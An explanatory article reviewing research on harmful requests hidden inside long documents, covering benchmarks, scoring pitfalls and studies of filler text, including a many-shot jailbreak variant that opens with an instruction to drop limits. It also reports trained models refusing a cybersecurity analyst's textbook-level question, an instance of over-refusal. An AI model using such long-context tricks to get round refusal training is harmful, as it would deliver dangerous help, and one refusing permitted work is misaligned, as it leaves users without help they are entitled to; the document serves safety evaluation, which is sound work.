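# Harmful Requests Buried in Long Documents and Distractor-Heavy Inputs

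## A harmful request alone and inside a long input

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with building a weapon or committing fraud. A model that declines such a request on its own sometimes complies when the same sentence appears inside a long report, a batch of search results or a list of unrelated chores. A buried request is a harmful request placed inside or beside a much longer text, and the short-long gap is the difference this placement makes to the model's safe behaviour. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, found a gap in all 16 models they compared. The surrounding text does not have to be malicious. People routinely paste contracts and whole codebases into these systems, and software agents, which work through a task over many steps, build up long histories.

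Buried requests differ from two problems often discussed alongside them. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page or file, and the model follows them as if the user had given them, whereas a buried request is something the user wants done. In many-shot jailbreaking, the long text is itself harmful, since it consists of invented dialogues in which an assistant answers dangerous questions, while the text around a buried request can be entirely harmless.

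### Tokens and context windows

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI estimates that 1,000 tokens are about 750 English words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can work with at once, including both the input and the reply. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a working memory.

Developers once trained models on sequences of 512 to 2,048 tokens, and by 2023 the longest context windows had reached 100,000. As of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 accepts a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. Subquadratic's December 2 announcement, *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), describes a model with a window of 4 million. Even in a 100,000-token input, a harmful request of 20 words, or about 27 tokens, makes up less than 0.03% of what the model reads.

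### How models learn to refuse

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, does little to make the model refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and got harmful answers to 68.6% of them. The version Meta then trained for chat gave no harmful answers.

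Refusals come from the training that follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, some of which are refusals. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for this. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used both kinds of training for its Llama 3 models and mixed in borderline requests so that the models would not start refusing legitimate ones.

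OpenAI has since changed what it rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the older approach as a binary choice, in which the model either complies in full or refuses, depending on the intent it infers from the prompt. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead scored each answer between 0 and 1 for safety and again for helpfulness, then multiplied the two scores to get the reward, so a plainly unsafe answer earns nothing however useful it is. In principle, a rule about answers should carry over to long inputs better than a rule about prompts, since dangerous instructions in an answer are equally dangerous wherever the request appeared. But OpenAI made the change to deal with ambiguous requests, so the argument about long inputs is an extrapolation.

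Most of the examples in this kind of training are short. For Llama 3, Meta made long examples about 0.1% of the fine-tuning mix and used only short ones in preference training. A typical safety example is a brief request followed immediately by a refusal. A request followed by 50 pages of text looks quite different, and *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers this mismatch as one reason refusals weaken. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of agents with long inputs, similarly suggests that long tasks fall outside what the model has learned to handle because training concentrates on short sequences.

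Both are hypotheses. The most direct test comes from *LongSafety* (2024), in which Huang, Liu and colleagues built 17,000 safety examples averaging 40,900 tokens, then made a second set with the same questions and answers but without the long texts. This is a separate work from the benchmark of the same name by Lu and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were trained on each set, along with general long-document data. The models trained on the short safety examples improved less on a long-input safety test. So learning to refuse harmful requests and learning to read long documents separately does not fully teach a model to refuse harmful requests in long documents. The evidence covers only two small models, though, and the test was multiple choice, so it measured whether a model could pick out the safe answer, not whether it would write one.

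Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions. When the researchers forced the pretrained model, which had no safety training, to begin with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. Once a reply gets past its opening words without refusing, the training does little to return it to a refusal. The problem persisted under standard methods two years later. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a staged version on three models and found that the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of the answer.

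This may be relevant to buried requests. A reply to a question about a long document normally starts by discussing the document, so it is already past the point where a refusal would usually appear. This is an inference, because both sets of measurements track safety along the length of the answer, not the length of the input.

### The basic experiment

The standard way to measure the short-long gap is simple. A researcher takes a fixed list of harmful requests and poses each one alone, then poses the same requests inside a longer text and compares the results. Three things about the surrounding text can vary:

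- its length, from nothing to tens of thousands of tokens or more
- its subject, which may be random material, ordinary prose on another topic, or prose on the same topic as the request
- the position of the request, which may come before the text, after it or somewhere in the middle

Shah and colleagues varied all three, using 80 requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful tasks. Changing one thing at a time matters because a request at the top of a long text on the same subject differs from a bare request in several ways, and comparing only those two cases would not show which difference weakened the refusal.

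The surrounding text should also be filler that the model does not need to carry out the request. Shah and colleagues required that their added text not contain the answer. This is not always possible in benchmarks built from realistic documents. For the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, annotators wrote each instruction to fit a particular document, and 361 of the 1,543 cases ask for a summary or a rewrite. Without the document, the model may look safe only because it has nothing to summarise or rewrite. A realistic test is still useful, but part of the gap it measures may come from what the document supplies.

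### Scoring the answers

Researchers report the outcome using several measures, and the choice can greatly change how large the gap appears. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The non-refusal rate is one minus the refusal rate, so it counts even useless answers. The attack success rate is the share of requests that a judge, usually another model, scores as fulfilled. The safety rate is the share of responses that a judge scores as safe.

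Suppose a tester poses 100 harmful requests alone, then places each one in a long document. The numbers here are invented.

| Outcome | Alone | In a long document | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90 | 50 | −40 |
| Fulfilled | 5 | 20 | +15 |
| Neither | 5 | 30 | +25 |

Refusals fall by 40, but harmful answers rise by only 15. In the other 25 cases, the model neither refused nor gave a harmful answer. It may have summarised the document and ignored the request, talked vaguely about the topic, or started to comply and produced something muddled or wrong. The same results can be described accurately in three ways that give very different impressions: the non-refusal rate rises fivefold, from 10% to 50%; the attack success rate rises from 5% to 20%; or, if the judge counts confused answers as safe, the safety rate falls from 95% to 80%.

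Those 25 answers did no harm, but they are weak evidence of safety, because the model failed at the task rather than recognising the request and refusing it. A model with the same weakness in its refusals but a better ability to read long documents might complete some of these requests. Real data show a similar split between non-refusal and attack success. When Shah and colleagues lengthened the text given to Mistral-7B-v0.3, a small open model, its non-refusal rate kept rising while its attack success rate fell from 58% to 54.5%. The model would have appeared increasingly dangerous if they had reported only non-refusals, and slightly safer if they had reported only attack success.

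The measures also have faults. Shah and colleagues detect refusals by checking whether an answer begins with one of a set of stock phrases, which is the usual HarmBench procedure. This check is repeatable and takes little compute, but it can miss a refusal in unusual wording. Also, under the training that Yuan and colleagues describe, a good answer may withhold the dangerous details and still offer general safety information. The check could count such an answer as a non-refusal even though it isn't a failure.

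Refusals can also make a model look safer than it is. In *When Refusals Fail*, some models refused much more often once the added text passed a certain length, and the researchers suspected that something other than safety training caused these refusals. Counting refusals gives a model that declines because it cannot handle the long input the same score as one that declines because it recognised the harm. Testing harmless requests at the same lengths would help to distinguish these cases.

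Safety rates need the most care, because each study defines its own. Lu and colleagues run every long case twice, with the instruction before the document and then after it, and count the case as safe only if both responses are safe:

$$SR_{long} = \frac{\text{cases where both responses are safe}}{\text{all cases}}$$

The rule is sensible for judging whether a model is dependable, but it is stricter than the score for the short condition, where the model gets the instruction once, with no document. Some of the reported gap can therefore come from the scoring rule alone. If a model responded safely 80% of the time in each arrangement, and its lapses in the two were independent, it would score 64% on the long test. That is 16 points below a short score of 80%, even though the long document had not made either response less safe. Real lapses probably overlap more than that, which would shrink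 the effect.

### Finding one sentence in a long text

A model has to notice a buried request before it can refuse or fulfil it, so older research on retrieval is relevant. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a researcher hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, ran a harder variant with 10 to 30 short passages, exactly one of which held the answer. Accuracy was highest when that passage came first or last and lower in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy dropped by more than 20 points, at worst falling below the 56.1% it scored with no passages at all. Later studies did not always find this pattern. *HELMET* (2024), which tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models tended to favour the most recent text, and that the middle often beat the start. Early long-context models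 failed even the simple needle test, as Mai and Attia (2025) point out in *HELM Long Context*, but by July 2025 near-perfect scores were common. That month Hong, Troynikov and Huber, in *Context Rot*, reported that the needle's position made no notable difference in their version of the task, though all 18 models they tested still became less reliable as inputs grew, and passages that resembled the right answer made results worse. The harder tests of 2026 ask a model to pick out one particular item among several near-identical ones. For an eight-needle version, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) listed March scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 on inputs between 512,000 and a million. In December Subquadratic reported 92.6% for its Savant model at 4 million tokens on RULER, a different set of retrieval tasks. The best models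 can now find a single sentence in a text the length of several novels, so when they fail to refuse a buried request, it is harder to attribute the failure to not noticing it.

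## Benchmarks that compare short and long inputs

A model may comply with a buried request because it missed the harm or despite noticing it, and an ordinary safety score does not distinguish the two cases. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish them in *LongSafetyBench*, using multiple-choice questions. Three months later, Lu and colleagues released *LongSafety*, a benchmark in which models write full answers. Huang and colleagues also used the title *LongSafety* for the final version of their work, published in August 2025, but there the name refers to a set of training data, and their benchmark is still called LongSafetyBench.

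### The LongSafetyBench exam

LongSafetyBench has about 1,200 questions in ten tasks. Each question consists of a long text, a short query and several possible replies. Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote most of the replies, and people reviewed them.

In one task, the researchers insert a harmful statement into an unrelated text and ask the model about it, giving it four replies to choose from. Inventing an answer counts as failing to understand the task, reporting that the text contains no such statement counts as failing to find it, repeating the statement counts as finding it but overlooking the risk, and identifying it and explaining what is wrong with it counts as responding safely. The harm awareness score is the share of questions on which the model picks either of the last two replies, and the safe response score is the share on which it picks the last.

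The scheme fits some tasks poorly. Repeating a harmful statement without comment counts as harm awareness, though it shows only that the model found the statement. In two tasks based on crime novels, the second reply is full compliance and the third is compliance with a warning. In another task, the model must list a character's crimes and leave out the good deeds. Refusing is the worst choice because such a list does no harm. Two other tasks have only a safe and an unsafe reply.

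Most of the tasks also test something other than a buried request. One is a many-shot jailbreak. Another pairs questions from the US medical licensing exam with textbook chapters, and a wrong answer counts as unsafe. The task closest to a buried request has a user claim to have a respectable profession and ask an unsafe question, with material from Wikipedia attached. It supplies 163 of the questions, and its texts average 6,883 words.

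The crime novels average 93,250 words, which raises the average length for the whole exam. Huang and colleagues reported that overall average as 41,889 words in 2024 and as 41,900 tokens in 2025. The unit is probably tokens, because the word counts they list for each task give an average of about 33,000 words, or 44,000 tokens.

### Scores on the exam

The table shows the scores, in percent, of eight of the ten models in the 2024 version. The last column covers only the task with the unsafe question and the Wikipedia material, and the bottom row shows the scores expected from random choice.

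| Model | Harm awareness | Safe response | Safe response, unsafe question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 | 62 | 91 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68 | 55 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74 | 50 | 54 |
| Qwen2-72B | 63 | 47 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 | 42 | 37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60 | 39 | 55 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 62 | 37 | 21 |
| GLM-4-9B | 42 | 27 | 29 |
| Random choice | 50 | 30 | 25 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that most models respond safely less than half the time. That summary makes the mid-ranked models seem less safe than they were and the lowest-ranked models seem safer. GLM-4-9B, at the bottom, did no better than guessing. Some failures probably had little to do with safety, because when a model's output did not closely match any of the replies, the researchers recorded the worst reply as its answer. GLM-4-9B scored 1% on the medical questions, where guessing would score 50%, so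 it may not have answered in the required form.

A low safe response score does not always mean harmful output. On the task with the inserted statement, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 41% both for finding the harmful statement and for responding safely, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 33% on both. Since the two scores are equal, neither model repeated the statement. In the remaining cases, they either invented something or reported that the statement was missing. Llama-3.1-70B found the statement in 82% of cases but responded safely in only 41%, which means it repeated the statement in another 41%.

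To check whether the exam format caused the missed statements, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo an ordinary needle-in-a-haystack test about the best thing to do in San Francisco. The needle was either harmless or recommended robbing a bank. GPT-4 Turbo retrieved the harmless needle but was much more likely to report that the harmful one was missing. The researchers concluded that models tend to ignore harmful content in long texts. Safety training may instead make the model avoid repeating the sentence and give a false reason. The retrieval scores are consistent with both explanations.

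### Comparing the exam with short tests

LongSafetyBench does not include versions of its questions without the long text, so it does not measure the short-long gap directly. Huang and colleagues compared their ranking of models with a public ranking of short-input safety by Enkrypt AI, a security company. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from first to sixth, while Llama-3.1-70B rose from seventh to third. For the nine models on both lists, the rank correlation works out to about 0.47, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. This is weak evidence about the effect of length, because the comparison covers few models and the two tests also differ in content.

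In a more direct preliminary experiment, the researchers put irrelevant text of increasing length before questions from SafetyBench, a short multiple-choice safety test, and found that Llama-2-7B-Chat's scores fell significantly. But they had extended the model's context window to 16,000 tokens, well past the 4,096 that Meta designed it for, so the lower scores could reflect a general loss of reading ability just as easily as a specific loss of safety.

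### What a 32,000-token limit removes

In the 2024 version, Huang and colleagues shortened a text only if it exceeded the model's context window. In the 2025 version, they limited every input to 32,000 tokens to treat the models equally, and cut the middle out of anything longer. About two in five questions exceed that limit.

Cutting the middle out of a text can remove what the question is about. In the inserted-statement task, texts run up to 100,000 tokens, and the researchers placed the statement at 21 positions, spaced 5% of the text's length apart. Cutting a 100,000-token text to 32,000 leaves roughly the first and last 16%, which removes the statement at 13 of the 21 positions. Cutting a 64,000-token text to the same length removes it at 9 or more. A model that then correctly reports that there is no such statement gets no credit, so its score understates its safety. In other tasks,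 the cut could make the question easier by deleting the harmful passage from a document or most of the harmful dialogues from a many-shot jailbreak.

Llama-3.1-8B's results fit this explanation. In 2024, its safe response scores on the two tasks with inserted statements averaged 45.5%. In 2025, with the 32,000-token limit, the average was 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing. But the limit may not be the only cause of the drop, because the researchers also changed how they read the answers. Instead of letting the model write out its choice, they took the option to which it assigned the highest probability.

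Raising the limit to 64,000 tokens had no consistent effect. Llama-3.1-8B's overall score rose from 43.2% to 48.8%, Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 48.8% to 44.3%, and four other open models' scores changed by less than two points. A higher limit makes the inputs longer and also restores missing content, so the effect of length cannot be isolated from these figures.

### Training on long safety examples

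Huang and colleagues fine-tuned six small open models on their LongSafety data. The data covers eight tasks, which overlap with five of the benchmark's tasks. Safe response scores rose by 3.4 to 15.1 points. Qwen2.5-7B improved most, from 51.4% to 66.5%, which put it ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 60.7% and DeepSeek-V3 at 54.0%.

In 2024, an earlier training set of 11,000 examples raised the score of InternLM2.5-7B, a model from Shanghai AI Lab, from 43% to 73%. The final set raised the same model's score only from 40.9% to 47.2%. The earlier examples were multiple-choice questions, with the correct letter and its text as the target, while the final examples have written answers. Much of the earlier gain may therefore have come from practice with the test's multiple-choice format, and the smaller gain is the better guide to how much the training improved safety.

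The claim that short safety data is not enough is based on a comparison of several training sets, each mixed with general long-document data. HH-RLHF and BeaverTails are widely used sets of short safety examples. The figures are safe response scores in percent.

| Safety data in the mix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| BeaverTails | 46.4 | 50.8 |
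| LongSafety without the long texts | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| LongSafety | 54.5 | 63.7 |

The full LongSafety data did best with both models, but the version without long texts still produced a little over 60% of the improvement for each. That version also did clearly better than HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, which are just as short. How closely the training questions resemble the test questions seems to matter at least as much as how long they are.

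For Llama-3.1-8B, the remaining advantage of the long data comes largely from the many-shot task, where the model scored 41% after training on the short version and 66% after training on the full one. The overall score is an equally weighted average of ten tasks, so this task accounts for 2.5 of the 4.1 points between the two versions. This is unsurprising, because the researchers kept only the final dialogue when they shortened these examples, which removed the attack. We can learn little from it about harmful requests inside harmless documents. The results for Qwen2.5-7B support the claim better. Its score on questions about a single document was 55.6% after training on the short version and 63.8% after training on the full one, while its many-shot score barely differed.

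All six models gained more on the tasks that Huang and colleagues count as unseen than on those they count as trained. Qwen2.5-7B gained 23 points on the unseen tasks and 3 on the trained ones. The published averages can be reproduced only if the unseen group contains six tasks, but the paper describes five, so Huang and colleagues seem to have counted one trained task, probably the many-shot one, as unseen. That cannot explain Qwen2.5-7B's larger gain on unseen tasks, because the model already scored 80% on the many-shot task and had little room to improve.

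One explanation is that the models learned something general about safety. Another is that they became more likely to refuse, which would help most on tasks where refusing is the right reply. An example that the researchers present as a success is consistent with both. A user who claims to be a cybersecurity analyst asks about common hacking techniques. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B chose a general, textbook-style overview, and afterwards both refused. A real analyst might well call that over-refusal. Huang and colleagues found little or no loss of ability on general tests such as the MMLU knowledge exam, but those tests are not designed to detect over-refusal.

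The researchers trained on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and then tested on longer ones. Qwen2.5-7B kept its 15-point gain at limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, while Llama-3.1-8B's gain shrank from 7.4 points to 3.4 at 64,000 and 1.4 at 128,000. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, its exam score reached 56.9%, compared with 50.6% after the original training. On a set of short adversarial prompts, however, its safety score was 17.7% after the longer training, compared with 27.6% after the original training and 5.9% for the untrained model.

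### The benchmark by Lu and colleagues

Lu and colleagues' benchmark is closer to the basic experiment, because models must write an answer and the short condition leaves out the document. Its 1,543 cases cover seven kinds of safety issue and six types of task. The documents average 5,424 words, or about 7,200 tokens, roughly a sixth of the average input in LongSafetyBench. A three-part automated judge labels each answer safe or unsafe, and it was right on 92% of a sample of 500.

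The drop varied widely among the 16 models. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89.9% to 77.7%, GPT-4o from 73.7% to 40.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 74.2% to 13.4%. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B were almost equally safe on short inputs but 27 points apart on long ones, so testing only short inputs would not have revealed the difference.

These scores need adjusting before they can serve as a measure of the gap, because a long case needs two safe responses and a short case only one. If the document had no effect and a model's lapses were independent, the expected long score would be the square of the short one:

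$$SR_{long} = SR_{short}^2$$

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, this predicts 80.8%, three points above the observed score, so the scoring rule could account for about nine points of the model's twelve-point drop. For Llama-3.1-8B, the prediction is 55.1%, far above the observed 13.4%.

Independence is a strong assumption, since some requests are harder to handle safely than others. If each case has its own probability $p$ of a safe response, the expected share of cases with two safe responses is

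$$\overline{p^2} = \bar{p}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ measures how much it varies between cases. The variance is never negative, so uneven difficulty pushes the expected long score above the square. The rule then explains less of the drop, and the document explains more.

The share of safe responses can also be bounded without the assumption. Llama-3.1-8B gave two safe responses in 13.4% of its long cases and at least one unsafe response in the other 86.6%. If each of those other cases had exactly one unsafe response, 13.4 + 86.6/2 = 56.7% of all its long-input responses were safe. If both responses were unsafe in each of them, only 13.4% were safe. The same calculation gives a range for the other models, in percent.

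| Model | Short score | Long score | Short score squared | Possible share of safe responses on long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 | 77.7 to 88.9 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 54.3 | 40.4 to 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 55.1 | 13.4 to 56.7 |

Llama-3.1-8B's responses became less safe on long inputs by at least 17 points, regardless of how its unsafe responses were distributed. The minimum drop is 3.5 points for GPT-4o and about one point for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Llama-3.1-8B's gap is therefore large, but Claude 3.5 Haiku may have almost none, and GPT-4o's could be modest or severe. The short and long scores would be comparable if each short request were also posed twice and both responses had to be safe.

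The judge's mistakes also count twice under this rule. If it wrongly labelled a random 8% of safe answers as unsafe, a perfectly safe model would score 92% on short inputs and about 85% on long ones, an apparent gap of seven points. The actual effect could be smaller or larger, because the judge's 92% accuracy figure is not broken down by safe and unsafe answers or by short and long inputs.

Lu and colleagues kept the instructions that were most likely to elicit harmful answers. This is sensible in a stress test, but it means that a safety rate of 40% does not predict how often a model fails in everyday use. The selection could also exaggerate the gap between the short and long conditions. If it depended on how models responded with the document present, the benchmark would over-represent instructions that happen to elicit harmful answers when paired with documents, and this would account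 for some of the gap.

The documents are on the same subject as the harmful instruction, so the main scores combine the effect of extra text with the effect of its topic. Lu and colleagues tested the two separately and found that each can make answers less safe.

### Later tests

An outside run roughly reproduced the most extreme of these scores. The documentation for LOOM-Scope, a toolkit for running long-input benchmarks, lists 13.4% and 11.12% for a small Llama model. It labels the second figure as the published one, but Lu and colleagues reported 13.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the labels appear to be swapped. The agreement suggests that the low score is repeatable, but not that the scoring rule is sound, since the rule would affect both runs in the same way.

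Both groups tested models from early 2025 or before, and newer models can do much better when the request is explicit. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) studied requests scattered through long inputs. When HarmBench requests were stated word for word in inputs of 64,000 tokens, OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B responded safely to 92% and 91% of them. Those inputs are about nine times as long as the average document in Lu and colleagues' benchmark. The requests and scoring differ, so the comparison does not measure progress, but it shows that models can score far above 13% on long inputs.

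*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) examines how well models detect harmful material in a long text. *LongGuard* (2026) tests safety classifiers while varying the length, the surrounding text and the position of the harmful content. *When Refusals Fail* tests agents with up to 200,000 tokens of added text.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (September 2026) presents a benchmark that lengthens the input by continuing a conversation. On one starting prompt, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of safe responses fell from 90% to 28%. Safety generally began to decline around the third or fourth turn. After 30 to 40 turns, about half or more of the simulated user's messages were safe for much of the remaining conversation, but the model's replies stayed less safe than those messages and became even less safe near the end. If only the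 latest message mattered, the replies should have become safer as the messages did. Earlier harmful requests and the model's own concessions were still in the context window and may have influenced its later replies, although the experiment does not establish that they were the only cause. A harmless document contains neither, so a model could stay safe with one kind of long input and fail with the other.

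## How the amount and subject of surrounding text change refusals

Attaching a report on fraud to a request for help with fraud makes the input longer and adds a lot of text about fraud. Either change could weaken a refusal. Lu and colleagues tested them separately in two smaller experiments on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, varying the subject of the text in one and its length in the other.

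### Changing the subject

To test the effect of subject, the researchers drew 400 cases at random and posed each instruction in four ways: with no text, with words picked at random from a large vocabulary, with a document from a different category of safety issue, and with its own document. The three texts for each instruction had the same length, so any difference in results between them comes from the content.

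All four models were least safe with the matching document. Random words and mismatched documents produced similar safety rates. The subject affected the two GPT-4o models more than the Llama models, which scored much the same with all three kinds of text.

The mismatched documents come from the same benchmark, so they can also cover harmful subjects. An instruction about drug dealing might appear beside an article on hate speech, and a model that becomes more cautious around any disturbing material would look safer there than if the instruction appeared beside a cookbook. Random words gave similar scores, though, so this effect is probably small.

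The summaries and rewrites are a more serious problem because a model cannot do them without the right document. A random sample of 400 cases should include about 94 of them, so some of the apparent safety in the other conditions could come from models failing at the task.

Two of the published examples, which the researchers picked by hand, suggest that this is not the whole explanation. GPT-4o mini refused a request about hacking when it came alone but answered it when a related document came with it. Llama-3.1-8B did the same with a request about fake news. Neither document supplied the harmful content in the answer.

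### Changing the length

The length test used 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words. The researchers cut each document into 100-word paragraphs and had GPT-4o mini rate how relevant each one was to the safety topic. They then built shorter versions from the highest-rated paragraphs, so that even a 500-word version stayed on topic.

The Llama models' safety rates fell continuously as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe as the text grew from nothing to 500 words, then hardly changed as it grew further. Lu and colleagues infer that the text's relevance matters more than its length for the GPT-4o models.

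That is plausible, but length was not the only thing that changed. The most relevant paragraphs went in first, so longer versions had more related text in total but were less relevant on average. GPT-4o's flat scores could mean that extra length has no effect, or that the lower relevance roughly cancels the effect of the extra length. Lower relevance could explain the Llama models' decline only if less relevant text were more dangerous, which would contradict the test of subject. Their decline is therefore better evidence that the amount of text matters, although it does not show whether unrelated text would have the same effect.

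The size of GPT-4o's early drop is also uncertain. If the researchers kept the benchmark's rule that long cases need two safe responses, the number required doubled at the same point where GPT-4o's score fell. The rule would not affect the comparison between 500 words and longer texts, but with only 200 cases, the test could easily miss a further decline of a few points.

### Harmless text on the same subject

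Shah and colleagues avoided the problem of instructions that depend on a document by using 80 HarmBench requests that make sense alone. They put each request at the beginning, where it succeeded most often, and filled the rest of the input with harmless, informative prose on the same subject. Llama-3.1-8B wrote this filler for all four target models, so differences between the models are not due to different filler writers.

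The table shows attack success rates in percent. The last column gives a 95% interval for the change in percentage points.

| Model | Request alone | With long text | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 | 58.8 | +35.1 | +21 to +49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 42.5 | +18.8 | +5 to +33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23 | 29 | +6 | −8 to +20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 58 | 54.5 | −3.5 | −19 to +12 |

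If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates without and with the text, the margin on either side of the change is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{80}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{80}}$$

The number of successful requests to Llama-3.1-8B rose from 19 to 47, far more than sampling noise would explain. Qwen2.5-7B's increase is probably real too, but its size is very uncertain.

For Gemini 2.0 Flash, six percentage points amount to about five requests. The formula treats the two conditions as separate samples, although both used the same 80 requests, and a paired comparison can detect smaller effects. It does not help here. Suppose that exactly five requests changed from failure to success and none changed the other way, which is the most favourable possibility. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all five would go the same way one time in 16:

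$$2 \times 0.5^5 = 0.0625$$

That does not meet the usual threshold of one in 20, and any request that changed in the opposite direction would weaken the evidence. Gemini may have become slightly more vulnerable, but 80 requests are too few to tell.

Mistral-7B refused less often but did not fulfill more of the requests, which Shah and colleagues attribute to a loss of ability on long inputs. It was also already fulfilling 58% of the requests before they added any text, so its safety training could weaken less than that of the other models.

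### The comparison with unrelated filler

Shah and colleagues found that attack success on Llama-3.1-8B rose much less when the surrounding text was random HTML than when it was related prose. This counts against their claim that length itself is a primary driver of the loss of safety, even when the text is entirely harmless. If length were enough, the unrelated HTML should have worked about as well.

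But HTML differs from an educational passage in form as well as subject. It consists largely of tags and attributes, which may be easy for a model to ignore. Ordinary prose about gardening or railway history would have been a better control. The experiment shows that the kind of filler matters a great deal for this model, but not how much of the difference is due to the subject.

It also seems to conflict with the test of document subject by Lu and colleagues, in which the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, was about equally safe with related documents, unrelated documents and random words. One likely reason is that the model had little room to become less safe in that test. It scored only 13.4% on the full benchmark with matching documents, so if random words had already brought it close to that level, a related document could not lower the score much further. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues,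 the model started with an attack success rate of 23.7%, which left plenty of room for differences to show. The unrelated material also differed, since Lu and colleagues used real documents and random words, while Shah and colleagues used web code.

### Essays and placeholder text

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) also tested harmless filler. They replaced the harmful dialogues usually used in many-shot jailbreaking with several harmless alternatives, including essays by the investor Paul Graham and lorem ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use as placeholder text. They used 50 requests that models had refused under an ordinary instruction.

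However, every test with harmless filler began with an instruction telling the model to drop its limits, followed by the filler and then the request. The results therefore show how filler changes the effect of an existing jailbreak, but not whether filler alone can weaken a refusal.

The table gives the attack success rates of two Llama models, in percent.

| Input length in tokens | 8B, essays | 8B, mock Latin | 70B, essays | 70B, mock Latin |
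|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2,048 | 22 | 14 | 21 | 47 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 24 | 86 | 48 |
| 8,192 | 44 | 21 | 91 | 56 |
| 16,384 | 33 | 42 | 79 | 45 |
| 32,768 | 14 | 20 | 47 | 28 |
| 65,536 | 6 | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| 131,072 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 95 |

With only 50 requests, each rate could be off by as much as 14 points, so the smaller ups and downs mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Attack success rises over the first several thousand tokens and then falls, and Llama-3.1-70B becomes highly vulnerable again when mock Latin nearly fills its context window. For Qwen2.5-7B with the essays, success instead stayed below 14% up to 65,536 tokens and then jumped to 68% at the maximum length. The measured success rate therefore depends heavily on which length a researcher tests.

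Kim and colleagues conclude that length is the main factor and that content hardly matters, but their results on the shortest inputs are hard to reconcile with this. Some of their filler consisted of question-and-answer pairs of about 250 tokens each. Adding a single harmless pair raised Llama-3.1-70B's attack success rate from 3% to 83%, while adding a mock-Latin pair of about the same length and the same format raised it only from 2.5% to 4.5%. A 250-token addition is too short for length to explain the large effect. Perhaps an ordinary question followed by a helpful answer made the model more likely to answer the next question.

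Repeating one harmless pair more times did not steadily raise the success rate either. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate averaged 66% with one copy, 21% with 256 copies and 85% with 512.

The opening instruction may help explain the decline at middle lengths. Longer filler puts more distance between the request and the instruction meant to make the model comply, so the jailbreak may weaken along with the refusal training. The jump near the maximum length may partly reflect the scoring. The researchers told their judge, GPT-4o, that a model that agrees to a request has probably given a harmful answer. A confused reply from a model at the limit of its context window might therefore count as a success just because it was not a refusal.

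### A newer model and a book about horses

*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, September 2026) also found no steady decline in safety. Lowet and Kurzeja placed up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses before a jailbreak prompt and tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 259 harmful goals.

| Tokens of filler | Attacks resisted, % |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.8 |
| 8,192 | 52.5 |
| 16,384 | 50.6 |
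| 32,768 | 45.9 |
| 65,536 | 35.9 |

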